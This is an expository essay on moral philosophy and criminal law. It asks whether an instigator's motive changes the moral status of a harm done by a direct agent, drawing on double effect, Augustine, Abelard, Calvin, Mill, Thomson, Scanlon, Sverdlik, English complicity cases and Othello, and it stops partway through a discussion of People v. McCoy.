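# Instigators and agents: whether a difference in motive changes the moral status of the same outcome

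## Instigators, direct agents and what the question asks

An instigator deliberately gets another person to do a harmful act, and the direct agent is the person who does it. The two often act for different reasons. The direct agent may want revenge, while the instigator wants money or public safety. Theologians, philosophers and lawyers have long asked whether, when the harm is the same, that difference changes what anyone may do, which acts are wrong, or who deserves the blame.

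Suppose two neighbours, Hobbs and Marsh, have feuded for years over a shared drain. Carver, who knows them both, forges a letter in Marsh's handwriting that boasts of poisoning Hobbs's dog, which actually died of old age. Carver leaves the letter where Hobbs will find it. Hobbs reads it and goes next door with a spade. The two men fight, and Marsh is hospitalised with a fractured skull.

The outcome is the fractured skull. "Outcome" here means only the resulting state of affairs, apart from anyone's reasons, and a fall from a ladder could have produced the same one. Two people's acts led to it, one planting the letter and the other swinging the spade. Ordinary speech describes both acts the same way, since "Carver put Marsh in hospital" and "Hobbs put Marsh in hospital" both sound true. Anyone who asks whether "it" was wrong therefore has to say whether "it" means the injury, the blow or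 the letter.

Hobbs's motive, the further reason for which he acts, is revenge for the dog. Carver's might be greed: he wants Marsh too injured to work and short of money, so that Marsh will sell him a field. Or it might be rescue, if he has heard that Marsh plans to burn down an occupied house that night, the police will not listen, and putting Marsh in hospital is the surest way to stop him. Carver's intention towards Marsh is the same in both stories. Intention covers whatever a person aims to bring about, as an end or as a means, and in both stories Carver wants Marsh hurt as a means.

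In another version of the case, Marsh has stolen Carver's watch, and Carver wants Marsh out of the house for ten minutes so that he can take it back. Carver knows Hobbs's temper and fully expects an injury, but the injury is now a side effect, which he foresees but does not aim at. The plan would have worked just as well if Hobbs and Marsh had only shouted at each other over the fence for ten minutes. Motive and intention can therefore vary separately. The Carver who wants to prevent a fire has the best motive of the three, yet he intends the injury, while the Carver who wants his watch back does not.

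Criminal courts also distinguish motive from intention. At the 2019 trial of Benjamin Field for the murder of Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, the prosecution alleged that Field had killed to profit from a fraud over Farquhar's will. The judge told the jury, in directions reprinted in the Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), that the prosecution had to make them sure Field intended to kill but did not have to prove that motive.

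### Double effect

The line between intending a harm and foreseeing it is the basis of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause as a side effect a harm that he may not cause as a means to the same good end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives two traditional wordings, one from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* and one that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. They differ in detail, but both set four conditions, and an act has to meet all of them:

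1. The act is not wrong in itself. It is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent does not intend the harm, though he may foresee it and permit it.
3. The harm is not the means by which the good comes about.
4. The good is proportionate, that is, weighty enough to justify permitting the harm.

The ban on harm as a means adds a check on the order of causes, because it requires the good to come from the act itself and not by way of the harm. The ban may still look redundant, since anyone who uses a harm as a means also intends it.

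The standard illustration is a pair of wartime bombers. The terror bomber aims at civilians because their deaths will weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber aims at a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. In the example, both raids will kill the same number of people, with the same certainty. If dropping a bomb in war is not wrong in itself, both pilots meet the first condition, and both may be able to point to a large enough military gain to meet the last. Only the tactical bomber meets the two in between, because the terror bomber intends the deaths and relies on them to achieve the good he hopes for. If every civilian had reached a shelter, the terror bomber's raid would have failed, while the tactical bomber's would still have succeeded. According to the doctrine, the terror bomber therefore acts impermissibly, while the tactical bomber acts permissibly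 if the target is important enough to justify the deaths.

Because of that last proviso, the doctrine does not excuse every harm that the agent did not intend, though people often think it does. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine could not defend himself by saying that he only foresaw the death. The just war theorist Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that those who cause harm as a side effect must also accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to keep that harm small. Some versions of the doctrine are stricter than others. In traditional Catholic use, the ban on intending an innocent person's death is absolute. A secular version can make the weaker claim that a justification good enough for causing a harm as a side effect may not be good enough for causing it as a means.

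Both bombers may well have the same motive, to win the war. They differ in intention, so comparing them does not by itself show whether a difference in motive matters morally.

Philosophers usually credit the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence in the *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, 64, 7), though interpreters disagree over how much of the later four-part rule he had in mind. CCEL has an English translation online, *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*. Aquinas observes that a single act can have two results, one intended and one "beside the intention". A man who fights off an attacker may save his own life and kill the attacker. If he intends to save his life and uses no more force than he needs, his act is lawful. If he uses more, the act is unlawful despite the good intention. This limit on force is an early form of the proportionality condition.

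Aquinas continues that a private person may not intend the killing, but someone with public authority may, such as a soldier fighting the enemy or an officer of the court struggling with robbers, provided that he intends it for the public good. Even these men sin, he adds, "if they be moved by private animosity". Two soldiers may have the same intention, to kill the man in front of them, but different motives, one acting for the common good and the other out of hatred. Aquinas finds fault with the second. The article therefore makes one claim about intention and another about motive, and the two are easy to confuse.

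Carver fails the traditional doctrine's four conditions whichever of the three motives he has. If lying is wrong in itself, he fails at once, because a forged letter is a lie. To set the lie aside, suppose that Marsh really did poison the dog and write the letter, and that Carver merely leaves it where Hobbs will see it. The Carver who wants the field and the Carver who wants to prevent the fire then fail for the same reason, since each intends the injury and uses it as a means. The Carver who wants his watch arguably passes the two middle conditions but fails on proportion, because a watch doesn't justify a head injury.

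Whether Carver meets the middle conditions in the watch case is debatable. He needs Hobbs to keep Marsh busy, and he expects Hobbs to do it by assaulting him. It is unclear whether Carver can intend the assault without intending the injury. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to the chosen means that calling them side effects seems artificial, and philosophers have not agreed on how to draw the line. In 1989 Warren Quinn proposed redrawing it. On his version, the more serious kind of harming occurs when an agent deliberately involves the victims in something in order to further his purpose precisely through their involvement, and they are harmed partly as a result. The harm itself need not be useful to him. By that test, the plan to recover the watch belongs with the other two, because Carver draws Marsh into the fight and benefits from his being in it.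 Quinn did not rule out such harm absolutely, but he held that it needs a larger benefit to justify it than the same harm brought about indirectly.

### Principals, accomplices and innocent agents

Double effect was worked out for people who cause harm by their own acts. Carver's letter harmed Marsh only through Hobbs, who could have stayed at home. Criminal law has terms for this situation. A principal commits the crime, and an accomplice helps or encourages it. *Accomplice Liability* (Capps, 2020), a philosophy dissertation on the common law, gives a simple case in which Alice pays Peter to slip Violet's wallet into Alice's bag while Alice keeps Violet talking. Peter is the principal and Alice the accomplice, and the law holds both guilty of theft.

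Peter would clearly have stolen the wallet if he had programmed a drone to take it, but Alice is not normally said to have stolen it by using Peter. The usual explanation is a rule that a free and informed act by another person normally breaks the causal chain between what the first person did and the result. The law then attributes the result to the second person. Peter acts freely and a drone does not, so the taking is his. The law can still hold Alice responsible through complicity, which is responsibility for one's part in a wrong that another person commits. Theories differ considerably about what an accomplice is guilty of, and why.

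In England the leading authority on the rule is *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, which the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided in 2007. A man had supplied a drug to an adult who took it himself and died. Asked when such a supplier is guilty of manslaughter, the Lords answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never." The intervening act has to be free, deliberate and informed, and the Field case depended on whether the act was informed.

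Farquhar knowingly drank whisky and died, probably from its combined effect with a sedative. The prosecution argued that Field had given him the drink, intending him to die. The courts disagreed about whether Farquhar had made an informed decision to drink if he did not know what Field wanted. In 2021 the Court of Appeal thought the jury could find that he had not. It compared him to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a friend has promised to rescue him, when the friend secretly means to let him drown. In April 2026 a differently constituted Court of Appeal disagreed and quashed the conviction, holding that a secret intention did not change what Farquhar was doing when he drank. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the Crown's appeal, as Scottish Legal News reported in *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case* (December 2026). It held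 that *Kennedy* remains good law, and that a supplier's hidden wish for the drinker's death does not by itself make the drinker's decision uninformed. Field now faces a retrial.

Under English law, then, a direct agent's act is no less his own merely because he is mistaken about what the instigator wants. But the ruling does not clear every instigator of liability. Field could not be an accomplice because Farquhar committed no crime by drinking. Hobbs did commit a crime, so Carver could still be liable as an accomplice.

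An innocent agent is a direct agent through whom another person commits a crime and who is not guilty himself, for example because someone deceived or coerced him. The encyclopedia entry *Accomplices* describes a man who gives a courier a parcel without revealing that it contains a bomb. The courier is no more than "a giant fuse", and the sender is the killer. The same entry distinguishes doing harm through another person from merely causing another person to do harm. A ringleader who hires a safecracker without realising that the man is insane has in some sense caused the theft, but he has not committed it through the safecracker, because he never meant to exploit the man's incapacity. So whether a crime counts as the instigator's own can depend on what the instigator knew and planned, even when the direct agent's movements are the same.

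Hobbs differs from a courier because, although the letter deceived him about the dog, he knew he was attacking a man with a spade when the man was not attacking him. If the letter had said that Marsh was coming that night with a gun, and Hobbs had struck when Marsh reached into his coat, Hobbs would be much closer to an innocent agent and Carver much closer to a principal.

### Four questions in one

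"Does the instigator's motive make a difference?" is really four questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the rest.

*Is the outcome equally bad?* Marsh's skull fracture is equally severe whatever Carver wanted. A motive of rescue does not itself improve the outcome, though it may seem to because it brings to mind a house saved from fire. Saving the house would be a further result, which the motive does not guarantee. If Carver was misinformed and Marsh had no matches, Carver had the same motive but there was no such benefit. Facts about the victim can also affect how bad the outcome is. A person is liable to harm when he has lost, through his own conduct, the right not to be harmed in a certain way, and a would-be arsonist may be liable to forcible restraint. Whether Marsh is liable depends on what he has done, not on why Carver wrote the letter.

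Whether the instigator may act is a question of permissibility, which is separate from what the act shows about the instigator. Philosophers dispute whether motive bears on permissibility at all.

*May the direct agent act?* The answer can differ from the one for the instigator. Suppose that Hobbs comes through the gate with his spade, and Marsh, who has no way out, knocks him down with a single blow that fractures his skull. Marsh is now the direct agent. He has done nothing unlawful by Aquinas's standard of moderate force, but it hardly follows that Carver was entitled to arrange it.

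*How does blame fall on each?* Blameworthiness is how much blame a person deserves for an act. If the forged letter makes Hobbs less blameworthy, Carver does not automatically become more so, and both may deserve a great deal of blame. Capps notes that sometimes the principal is more culpable and sometimes the accomplice is. Courts make that comparison at sentencing, after finding both guilty of the same crime. Whether an act is permissible also does not settle whether the person deserves blame. Aquinas's hate-filled soldier may be a bad man acting permissibly, or his hatred may have made the killing itself wrong. Aquinas's remark about private animosity fits either reading.

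## The betrayal of Christ: one event ascribed to God and to Judas

Aquinas's remark about men "moved by private animosity" came late in an argument that Christian writers had been having since the fifth century. The argument began with a puzzle in the New Testament. Judas Iscariot, one of Christ's twelve disciples, took money to lead an armed party to Christ, whose arrest ended in his crucifixion. Christians hold that Judas did a terrible wrong, but also that God willed Christ's death and that it saved humanity. Paul writes that God "handed over" Christ, using the same verb that describes Judas's act in the Gospels.

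### Augustine on the handing-over

Augustine, the bishop of Hippo in Roman North Africa, preached on the puzzle in about 407, in the seventh of his homilies on the First Letter of John. The Latin for "handed over" is *tradidit*, and a person who hands something over is a *traditor*. In the English version printed in Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, Augustine observes that if Judas was a *traditor*, the Father would seem to be one too. The word would have stung, because North African Christians had split in the previous century over clergy accused of handing the scriptures to Roman persecutors, and the breakaway party called such a cleric a *traditor*. Paul also writes that Christ handed himself over, so the Father, Christ and Judas all appear to have done the same thing.

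Augustine answers that the Father was thinking of humanity's salvation, Christ of the price he was paying and Judas of the price he would get. He concludes that "the differing intention made the deeds different", and so Christians bless the Father and detest Judas, though both took part in the same deed. The homily goes on to the precept "Love, and do what you wish". Augustine's "intention" is wider than the modern term and includes motive. He asks with what mind and will a person acts, and his answers are love and money.

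Augustine discusses the good outcome in a commentary on Psalm 94, which the theologian Joseph Komonchak translated, also for Commonweal. Judas's act led to the redemption of all nations, and for Augustine no outcome could be better. Yet Judas earned punishment and no reward, because he acted for silver and not for anyone's salvation. Komonchak adds that God in no way wished for Judas's evil, though it became the occasion for Christ's courage and love.

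In *Letter XCIII*, written in about 408 to Vincentius, a bishop in a small schismatic group, Augustine used the argument to defend the use of imperial law to press schismatics back into the main church. He repeats that God is holy and Judas guilty in the same handing-over because their reasons differed. He then gives a human example. Paul's cruel captor handed him to jailers, while Paul, out of compassion, delivered a sinner to Satan, who is worse than any jailer, so that the man's spirit might be saved. Paul resembles a human instigator with a good motive, since he leaves a man to a malicious agent for the man's own benefit.

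Augustine concludes that people should consider the intentions of those who seek their welfare before accusing them of wrong. This is a weak defence of religious coercion, because a loving motive may clear a bishop of cruelty without showing that he had any right to call in the law. Vincentius could have replied that the law fined schismatics the same amount whatever the bishops felt about them.

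### Abelard's two hangmen

Peter Abelard, a logician who taught in Paris, returned to the Father, Christ and Judas in his *Ethics*, written in the late 1130s, and added the example of two men who hang the same criminal, one from zeal for justice and the other from an old hatred. Abelard stipulates that the hanging is the same act and that both men do what justice requires, but he holds that the first does it well and the second badly.

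The case of the two hangmen isolates motive better than the betrayal does, because the hangmen differ only in why they act. Both do the same thing with the same rope, and both intend the death, so the four conditions of double effect do not distinguish between them.

Abelard thought the difference in intention was decisive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Abelard*, he held that only the agent's intention determines the moral worth of an action, and that deeds in themselves are morally indifferent. One of his arguments concerns luck. Two men each have the money and the intention to build shelters for the poor, but a thief robs one of them before he can start. If deeds counted, the man who kept his money would be morally better than the man who lost it, and Abelard calls it insane to think that wealth could make people better. Another argument concerns ignorance.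 Twins who were separated at birth, and don't know they have a twin, meet as adults and marry. They have committed incest, but Abelard blames neither of them.

A deed therefore takes its goodness from the intention behind it. Abelard, in *On Sin*, an excerpt from the *Ethics*, compares a deed to the sentence "Socrates is seated", which is true while Socrates sits and false once he gets up, although the sentence itself has not changed. In the same way, a man may do the same thing twice, well the first time and badly the second, because his intention has changed.

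Abelard applied this principle to the men who crucified Christ. He argued that they did not know who Christ was and, if their ignorance was not negligent, were not to blame for killing him. Had they believed that they ought to crucify him and held back, they would have sinned by acting against their conscience. In about 1140, a church council at Sens condemned the claim that the crucifiers had not sinned. Abelard thought a good intention had to conform to the Golden Rule as well as be sincere. He also did not expect courts to judge as God does, since a court that punishes to set an example has no reason to examine motives. He thought a court could rightly punish a grieving mother who had accidentally smothered her baby while keeping it warm, so that other mothers would take more care.

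Peter Lombard, whose *Sentences* became the standard theology textbook of the Middle Ages, answered Abelard by quoting Augustine at length. Augustine had also written that some acts are wrong whatever their purpose, and that a man may not steal to feed the poor. On this reading, "Love, and do what you wish" does not permit every act done out of love. Suppose that Judas had understood what the death would achieve and had sold Christ out of love for humanity. Under the homily's principle alone, his deed would have the same moral status as the Father's. But if betraying an innocent man is wrong in itself, the betrayal is still forbidden, even though his love makes him a better man than the Judas of the Gospels. The first condition of double effect imposes the same restriction. If getting someone to do wrong is also an act that no purpose can justify, an instigator's good motive is not weighed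 at all.

### Calvin on God, Satan and the raiders

In the biblical book of Job, God lets Satan test whether Job, a rich and upright man, will stay faithful when he loses everything. Among the disasters that follow, Chaldean raiders kill Job's men and drive off his animals. The Protestant reformer John Calvin discusses the raid in his *Institutes of the Christian Religion* (II.4.2), in the chapter titled *How God Works in the Hearts of Men* on CCEL. He calls Satan "the instigator of the whole", but Job says that the Lord has taken his goods away. Calvin asks how the same work can belong to God, Satan and the raiders without excusing Satan or making God the author of a crime.

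He answers that God, Satan and the Chaldeans differed in their ends and in how they acted. God meant to exercise Job's patience, Satan meant to drive him to despair, and the Chaldeans wanted plunder. God permitted Satan to afflict Job and handed the Chaldeans over to Satan. Satan then incited these "already depraved" men, who rushed into the crime and were guilty of it.

The difference in manner goes beyond Augustine's argument, but Calvin himself weakens it. Permitting a crime seems very different from committing one, yet in the next section he writes that talk of permission is "too weak to stand", because the Bible describes God as hardening and turning hearts. Calvin argues that God did more to Pharaoh than fail to soften him, and that God hardened another king, who barred the Israelites' way, in order to deliver him into their hands. In such cases, according to Calvin, God directs people's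 plans and excites their wills, with Satan as his minister.

Once Calvin has said this, two differences of manner remain. God works through an intermediary, and he works on people who are already wicked. Neither would do much to excuse a human being. Someone who pays a go-between to hire a killer is no less responsible for the killing, and Carver could truthfully say that Hobbs had a violent temper before any letter arrived. Calvin's argument therefore depends mostly on God's purpose and on his standing as a judge carrying out a just sentence. The raid is hard to see as a just sentence, because Job had done nothing to deserve one and the men who died had no part in the trial of his patience.

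Calvin also quotes with approval Augustine's narrower claim that men's sinning is their own doing, but the particular result of their sinning is due to God's power. On this account, God directs a will that is already bad and does not make it bad. A human case would be someone who meets a robber heading to one house and sends him to another. The robber would have robbed a house anyway, and the person who redirected him is responsible for which house was robbed.

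### Where the likeness to a human instigator fails

Aquinas denied that God instigates sin even in this reduced sense. According to the *Summa Theologiae* (I-II, 79, 1), a person can cause another's sin directly, by inclining his will towards it, or indirectly, by failing to prevent it. God does not cause sin directly, because to sin is to turn away from God, and God draws all things towards himself. He does not cause it indirectly either. He may withhold help that would have kept someone from sinning, but failing to prevent something counts as causing it only when there was a duty to prevent it. A pilot is responsible for a wreck if he stops steering a ship that he could and should have steered, whereas Aquinas holds that God withholds help only as his wisdom and justice require. Aquinas says elsewhere that nobody may induce another person to sin, though one may sometimes use a sin for a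 good end.

Aquinas also discusses the handing-over itself (III, 47, 3). He says the Father handed Christ over by ordaining the suffering beforehand, giving Christ the will to undergo it, and not shielding him from his persecutors. He does not include inciting Judas. He agrees with Augustine that the Father acted from love and Judas from greed, and that this is why people praise one and blame the other. But if this account is right, the Father and Judas also did quite different things, since Judas took the money and led the way to the garden. Using the same verb for both makes two acts with one outcome look like a single act.

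Carver used a lie to incline Hobbs's will towards a wrong, which Aquinas says God never does to anyone's will.

Another difference is the victim's consent. Aquinas grants that it would be wicked and cruel to hand an innocent man over to death against his will, but replies that Christ was willing, and Marsh did not consent. Aquinas also believed that God, as the lord of life and death, can take any life without injustice, whereas a human being needs some ground for harming another, such as defence or public authority. God is also supposed to know what will come of the evil he permits, while a human instigator has to guess: Hobbs might have killed Marsh, or been killed by him.

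The theologians' case therefore does little to excuse an instigator. Even if love explains why the Father is blameless, he also had the victim's consent, authority over life and certainty about the result. Abelard's hangmen are a better test of motive because both have the same authority and do the same thing.

### Mill, Thomson and Scanlon: motive and the doer

Many philosophers since have accepted Abelard's contrast between the two men but denied that it shows anything about the hanging itself. In chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill writes that someone who saves a drowning man does what is right, whether he acts from duty or in the hope of payment. For Mill, the motive affects the worth of the agent and not the morality of the act. A clergyman, J. Llewellyn Davies, objected by asking whether a tyrant also does right if his enemy jumps into the sea to escape him and he pulls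 the man out in order to torture him.

Mill replied in a footnote to the 1864 edition that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in more than motive, because his rescue is the first step of a different and far worse act. Mill holds that the morality of an act depends on the intention, meaning what the agent wills to do. The motive is the feeling that makes him will it, and it affects the morality of the act only if it changes the act. Mill uses "motive" more narrowly than most people do. For him, Carver's plan to buy Marsh's field cheaply is part of the intention, and only the greed behind the plan is a motive. Some apparent disagreements about motive are really about whether a person's further plans count as motive or intention.

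W. D. Ross also argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that duty can require only what a person is able to do. A man can choose to repay a debt, but he cannot choose to repay it out of gratitude if he feels none. So his duty is to repay it, whatever his motive.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that intention, which Mill had exempted, is also irrelevant to whether an act is permissible. In *Self-Defense* (1991) she imagines a wartime pilot ordered to bomb a town that has a munitions factory. The bombing will also kill children. He asks us whether he may drop the bombs, and we say that he may if he would be aiming at the factory but not if he would be aiming at the children. Thomson finds this reply absurd. The pilot should consider the target, the children and the state of the war, and he would learn nothing relevant by examining his intentions. She makes the same point in a later article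 on assisted suicide. A dying patient needs a dose of morphine that will probably kill him, and the only doctor present would be glad of his death. Thomson thinks a principle that left the patient in agony because the doctor was malicious would be a poor one. In her view, people confuse whether someone may do a thing with whether doing it shows him to be a bad person.

T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) explains why the two are easy to confuse. A moral principle identifies the facts that count for and against an act, so people can use it both to decide what to do and to criticise how someone decided. A man who keeps a promise only because a witness is watching has done what the principle requires, but he has ignored the reason it provides. For Scanlon, an agent's reasons usually affect the *meaning* of what he does, which is its significance for his relations with other people, and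 meaning is the proper basis of blame.

Scanlon accepts that an agent's reasons sometimes affect permissibility. They can be evidence of what a person will do next. If someone wants to cook dinner in order to poison the guests, that is a good reason to keep him out of the kitchen. And some acts are objectionable largely because of what they express. Someone who feigns affection deceives a friend who is counting on it being real, and an employer who turns applicants away out of contempt for their race insults them as well as denying them work. These concessions matter because the best examples against Scanlon's view are of much the same sort.

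### Replies from double effect and from Sverdlik

Defenders of double effect have offered different answers to Thomson. William FitzPatrick argued in 2003 that the doctrine concerns which ends can justify which acts, so the pilot need not examine his own mind. He can look at the factory to find out whether destroying it justifies a raid that will also kill children. This removes the absurdity, but it also seems to leave a pilot who secretly wants the children dead free to fly the raid if the factory justifies it. In 2005, Matthew Hanser compared acting with reasoning. Someone may have excellent evidence for a belief but hold it because of a silly inference, and we then criticise his believing it *on that ground*. Similarly, there may be good reason to drop the bombs, but a pilot who drops them for a bad reason may still act impermissibly.

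A further reply is that an intention guides what a person does next. As Michael Bratman pointed out in 1987, a bomber who aims at the children has to keep track of where they are. If he hears that the school has moved, he must change course, while a bomber who aims at the factory need not. Choosing an intention is therefore choosing how to act, and it seems reasonable to ask whether that choice is permissible.

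The claim that motive matters needs a separate argument, because the two bombers may have the same motive, and a defender of double effect can agree with Mill about the feelings behind an intention.

*Motive and Rightness* (Sverdlik, 2011) is the first book-length treatment of the question. Sverdlik defends the claim that at least one action would, for example, be permissible from one motive and wrong from another because of the difference in motive. The claim is modest, since a single example would prove it. He defines a motive as the ultimate desire that explains an action or some feature of it. If a man drinks coffee because he wants to be alert, his motive is the desire for alertness, not the desire for coffee.

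His main example is a refusal to shake someone's hand. People may ordinarily decline a handshake, but it seems wrong to do so out of racism. Garrett Pendergraft, who reviewed the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, explains how Sverdlik accounts for this. Consequentialists judge acts by the value they bring about. Sverdlik finds two faults in the argument that they should therefore side with Mill, since a motive is not a consequence. The act itself may have value or disvalue, which its motive could affect. And the same kind of act may have different effects when people do it from different motives, as killing from revenge generally differs in its effects from killing for gain. On this second point, which Sverdlik calls extrinsic consequentialism, motives matter through the difference they make to how someone acts and how others respond.

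Sverdlik also answers the argument from choice. People often have several motives at once. A woman may know that she could visit her brother out of affection or in order to gloat, and be able to let either desire guide her. Sverdlik argues that when someone is aware of both desires and can act on either, acting from one may be wrong and acting from the other permissible. Ross's point then holds only for someone who lacks the better motive.

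Pendergraft is inclined to agree that motives matter, but he doubts Sverdlik's explanation of why. On Sverdlik's account, a motive cannot make an act wrong if the agent conceals it so well that it changes neither how he acts nor how anyone takes the act. Sverdlik admits that this is a drawback, since it is odd that racism should stop making a refusal wrong just because the racist hides it well enough. Pendergraft gives his own handshake case, in which the racist is mistaken about the other man's race. He thinks the refusal is still wrong, which suggests that the motive by itself makes it wrong.

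Scanlon could easily accept the ordinary handshake case as an act that is wrong because it expresses an insult. The perfectly concealed refusal is a harder case for everyone. Calling it wrong requires the view that a motive alone can make an act impermissible, apart from the act's effects and what it conveys to anyone. Even Sverdlik, who disagrees with Mill, does not hold that view.

### The hangmen again

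Suppose, as Abelard did, that the criminal deserves his sentence and that the law permits hanging him. Suppose too that each hangman was lawfully appointed.

On Thomson's and Scanlon's view, both may carry out the hanging. If the only hangman in the district hated the prisoner, the sentence would still stand. A hangman unsure whether he may proceed would do better to check the warrant than to examine his feelings. A hangman's hatred of the prisoner is a reason to think worse of him, and to watch him in case he is slow to open a reprieve.

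In *The Guilty Mind*, Mann states a principle that many people would accept at first sight: a person is culpable for an act only if he does it intentionally in circumstances that make it impermissible. The hanging is permissible, so by this principle the hateful hangman is not culpable for it. Someone who accepts the principle but still wants to blame him must blame him for something else, such as nursing the grudge, or say that hanging from hatred was impermissible after all. Scanlon would give up the principle. He thinks people can deserve blame for permissible acts, because blame is a response to the reasons they acted on.

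On Sverdlik's theory, the hateful man's motive may make the hanging wrong if it alters the act or its effects. It does so if he taunts the prisoner and ties the knot so that the prisoner strangles slowly, or if the crowd goes home believing that it has watched a vendetta. If he hides his hatred completely and works exactly as his colleague would, Sverdlik's theory permits the hanging, as Scanlon's does. The two sides of the modern dispute therefore disagree about the handshake but agree about a hanging in which the hatred changes nothing. Abelard's wording fits this better than his theory does, since he says that both men do what justice requires but only one of them does it well.

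Neither hangman is an instigator, but the example can be changed to include one. Suppose a magistrate wants the sentence carried out and, after everyone else has refused the job, persuades the man who hates the prisoner to take it. The magistrate's motive is good and the hangman's is bad, as with the Father and Judas. The magistrate has arranged only what the hangman was permitted to do. Without the warrant, he would have sent the hangman to commit murder, and his zeal for justice would not have changed that.

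Carver never had a warrant. In the story in which he wants to prevent a fire, the nearest thing to one is Marsh's plan to burn down an occupied house. On Scanlon's view, if that plan made it permissible to put Marsh in hospital, it was equally permissible for a Carver who knew of the plan but cared only about the field. Sverdlik could reply that the two Carvers would behave differently if Marsh gave up the plan that afternoon. The Carver who feared a fire would want his letter back, while the one who wanted the field would leave it where it was.

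## Iago and Othello: an instigator worse than the killer

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago, an ensign in the Venetian army, hates his general, Othello, for promoting Cassio over him. He persuades Othello that Cassio is sleeping with Othello's wife, Desdemona, and plants her handkerchief in Cassio's room as proof. Othello smothers her in their bed. When he learns that she was faithful, he stabs himself, and the Venetians lead Iago away to torture and death.

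Both men intend Desdemona to die. Othello asks for poison, and Iago tells him to strangle her in her bed instead. Their reasons have little in common. Othello is jealous, but he also believes he is punishing a wrong, and he answers Iago's suggestion with "the justice of it pleases". Iago has no quarrel with Desdemona and uses her death to ruin her husband. The critic A. C. Bradley, in a passage that Shakespeare Navigators reprints, calls her the one person whom Iago cannot even imagine a reason to resent.

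Most playgoers think Iago the worse of the two. McAdams (2012), in *Vengeance, Complicity and Criminal Law in Othello*, agrees that someone who encourages a crime can be more responsible for it, and "more monstrous", than the person he encourages. Criminal lawyers have found this hard to fit into their doctrine because they usually start from the direct agent's crime when holding an instigator responsible.

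### Kadish on why Iago is an accomplice

Sanford Kadish, an American scholar of criminal law, gave the standard explanation in "Complicity, Cause, and Blame" (1985). He started from the rule that another person's voluntary act breaks the causal chain. Capps illustrates this rule with the theft of Violet's wallet.

Murder requires causing a death. Iago's lie led to Desdemona's death only through Othello's decision to kill her, so in the law's ordinary sense Othello caused the death and Iago did not. A court would have to acquit Iago of homicide unless he were liable on another ground, such as complicity. To establish complicity, the prosecution must prove only that Iago intentionally encouraged Othello to kill, not that he caused the death. Iago's liability then derives from Othello's crime.

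Kadish made an exception for innocent agents, but Othello is not one. He is sane, nobody has threatened him, and he knows that he is killing his wife.

An accomplice must also have the right state of mind. Kadish (1997), in *Reckless Complicity*, imagines a bedridden employee who needs papers from his employer's safe and gives the combination to a man he knows is a career burglar. The employee realises that the burglar may come back for the money, and the burglar does. The employee was reckless but did not intend to help with a burglary, so in general he is not an accomplice to it. Kadish suggests that one purpose of requiring intention is to ensure that the accomplice is as culpable as the principal's crime requires. He thinks the real reason for the requirement is an individualist ethic that people are not normally responsible for what others do, though he finds that ethic questionable.

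In a court that required intention, the Carver who only wanted his watch back might escape liability for the fractured skull. Iago would not, because he intends the killing, and he would be equally liable whether he acted from envy, for money or for the good of Venice. But requiring intention sets only a minimum for liability, and leaves open what should happen when the accomplice is more culpable than the principal.

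### *Richards* and *Howe*

If an accomplice's guilt derives from the principal's, it is hard to see how it could be greater. Lanham (1980), in *Accomplices, Principals and Causation*, reports the orthodox view that an instigator is liable as an accomplice only if the direct agent is guilty of an offence. The common law once also required a court to convict the principal before it could convict an accessory, meaning an accomplice who was absent from the crime. No court could convict a principal who had killed himself. McAdams argues that Iago exploits the law of the time by staying away from the bedroom and talking Othello out of using poison, so that he will remain an accessory. This would let him escape liability for the death in a variety of circumstances, presumably including Othello's suicide.

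In *R v Richards*, an English case reported in 1974, Isabelle Richards had paid two men to beat her husband badly enough to put him in hospital for a month. They wounded him, but not seriously. The jury convicted the men of unlawful wounding and Richards of the graver crime of wounding with intent to cause serious harm, because she had that intent and they did not. The Court of Appeal reduced her conviction to unlawful wounding, reasoning that she could not be guilty of a graver offence than the one the men had committed.

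The decision is less odd than it sounds, because Richards never got the injury she had paid for. Iago got the death he wanted, yet under the same limit, anything that reduced Othello's crime, such as a loss of self-control, would also reduce Iago's, even though Iago was calm.

English judges turned against *Richards* in the case of Burke and Clarkson, one of several appeals that the courts heard together as *R v Howe*. Burke had shot a man and said he had acted out of fear of Clarkson. In *Regina v. Howe* (1986), the Court of Appeal considered whether someone who forces another person to kill can be guilty of murder if the killer is guilty only of manslaughter, a less serious form of unlawful killing. The judges thought he could, and that *Richards* was wrong. They had in mind a man who hands over a gun he knows is loaded with live ammunition, says it holds blanks, and sends the other person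 to frighten someone with it. If the target dies, the person who fired is guilty of manslaughter at most, and it seemed absurd that the deceiver should escape a murder conviction for that reason.

The House of Lords in *R v Howe* (1987) agreed, though its view on this point did not decide the appeal. It also held that duress is no defence to murder, so Burke's fear could not have reduced his crime to manslaughter.

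The person with the gun thought he was firing blanks, whereas Othello knew he was killing, so a court could accept the example and still hesitate over Iago. Parliament has since answered part of the question for England. Under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, a killer who lost self-control may be guilty only of manslaughter, but his partial defence does not reduce the crime of anyone else involved.

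### *People v. McCoy*

The California Supreme Court discussed Iago by name in *People v. McCoy* (2001), a case about a 1995 drive-by shooting in Stockton. According to the court, Ejaan McCoy was driving, with Derrick Lakey beside him and others in the back. McCoy approached four people on a street corner, leaned out of the window and shouted something. He and Lakey then fired handguns at the group. Two of the four were hit, one fatally, and someone fired back and wounded Lakey. The fatal bullets came from McCoy's gun. Yeager's *Two Cases in Complicity* (2024) adds that Lakey's bullets hit nobody.

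McCoy testified that someone had shot at him near the same place earlier that day, and that he fired because he saw a man holding what looked like a gun, which was in fact a can of beer. In California, a person who kills in the honest but unreasonable belief that he must defend himself is guilty of voluntary manslaughter because he lacks malice. "Malice" here is the legal term for the state of mind that murder requires, and does not mean spite.

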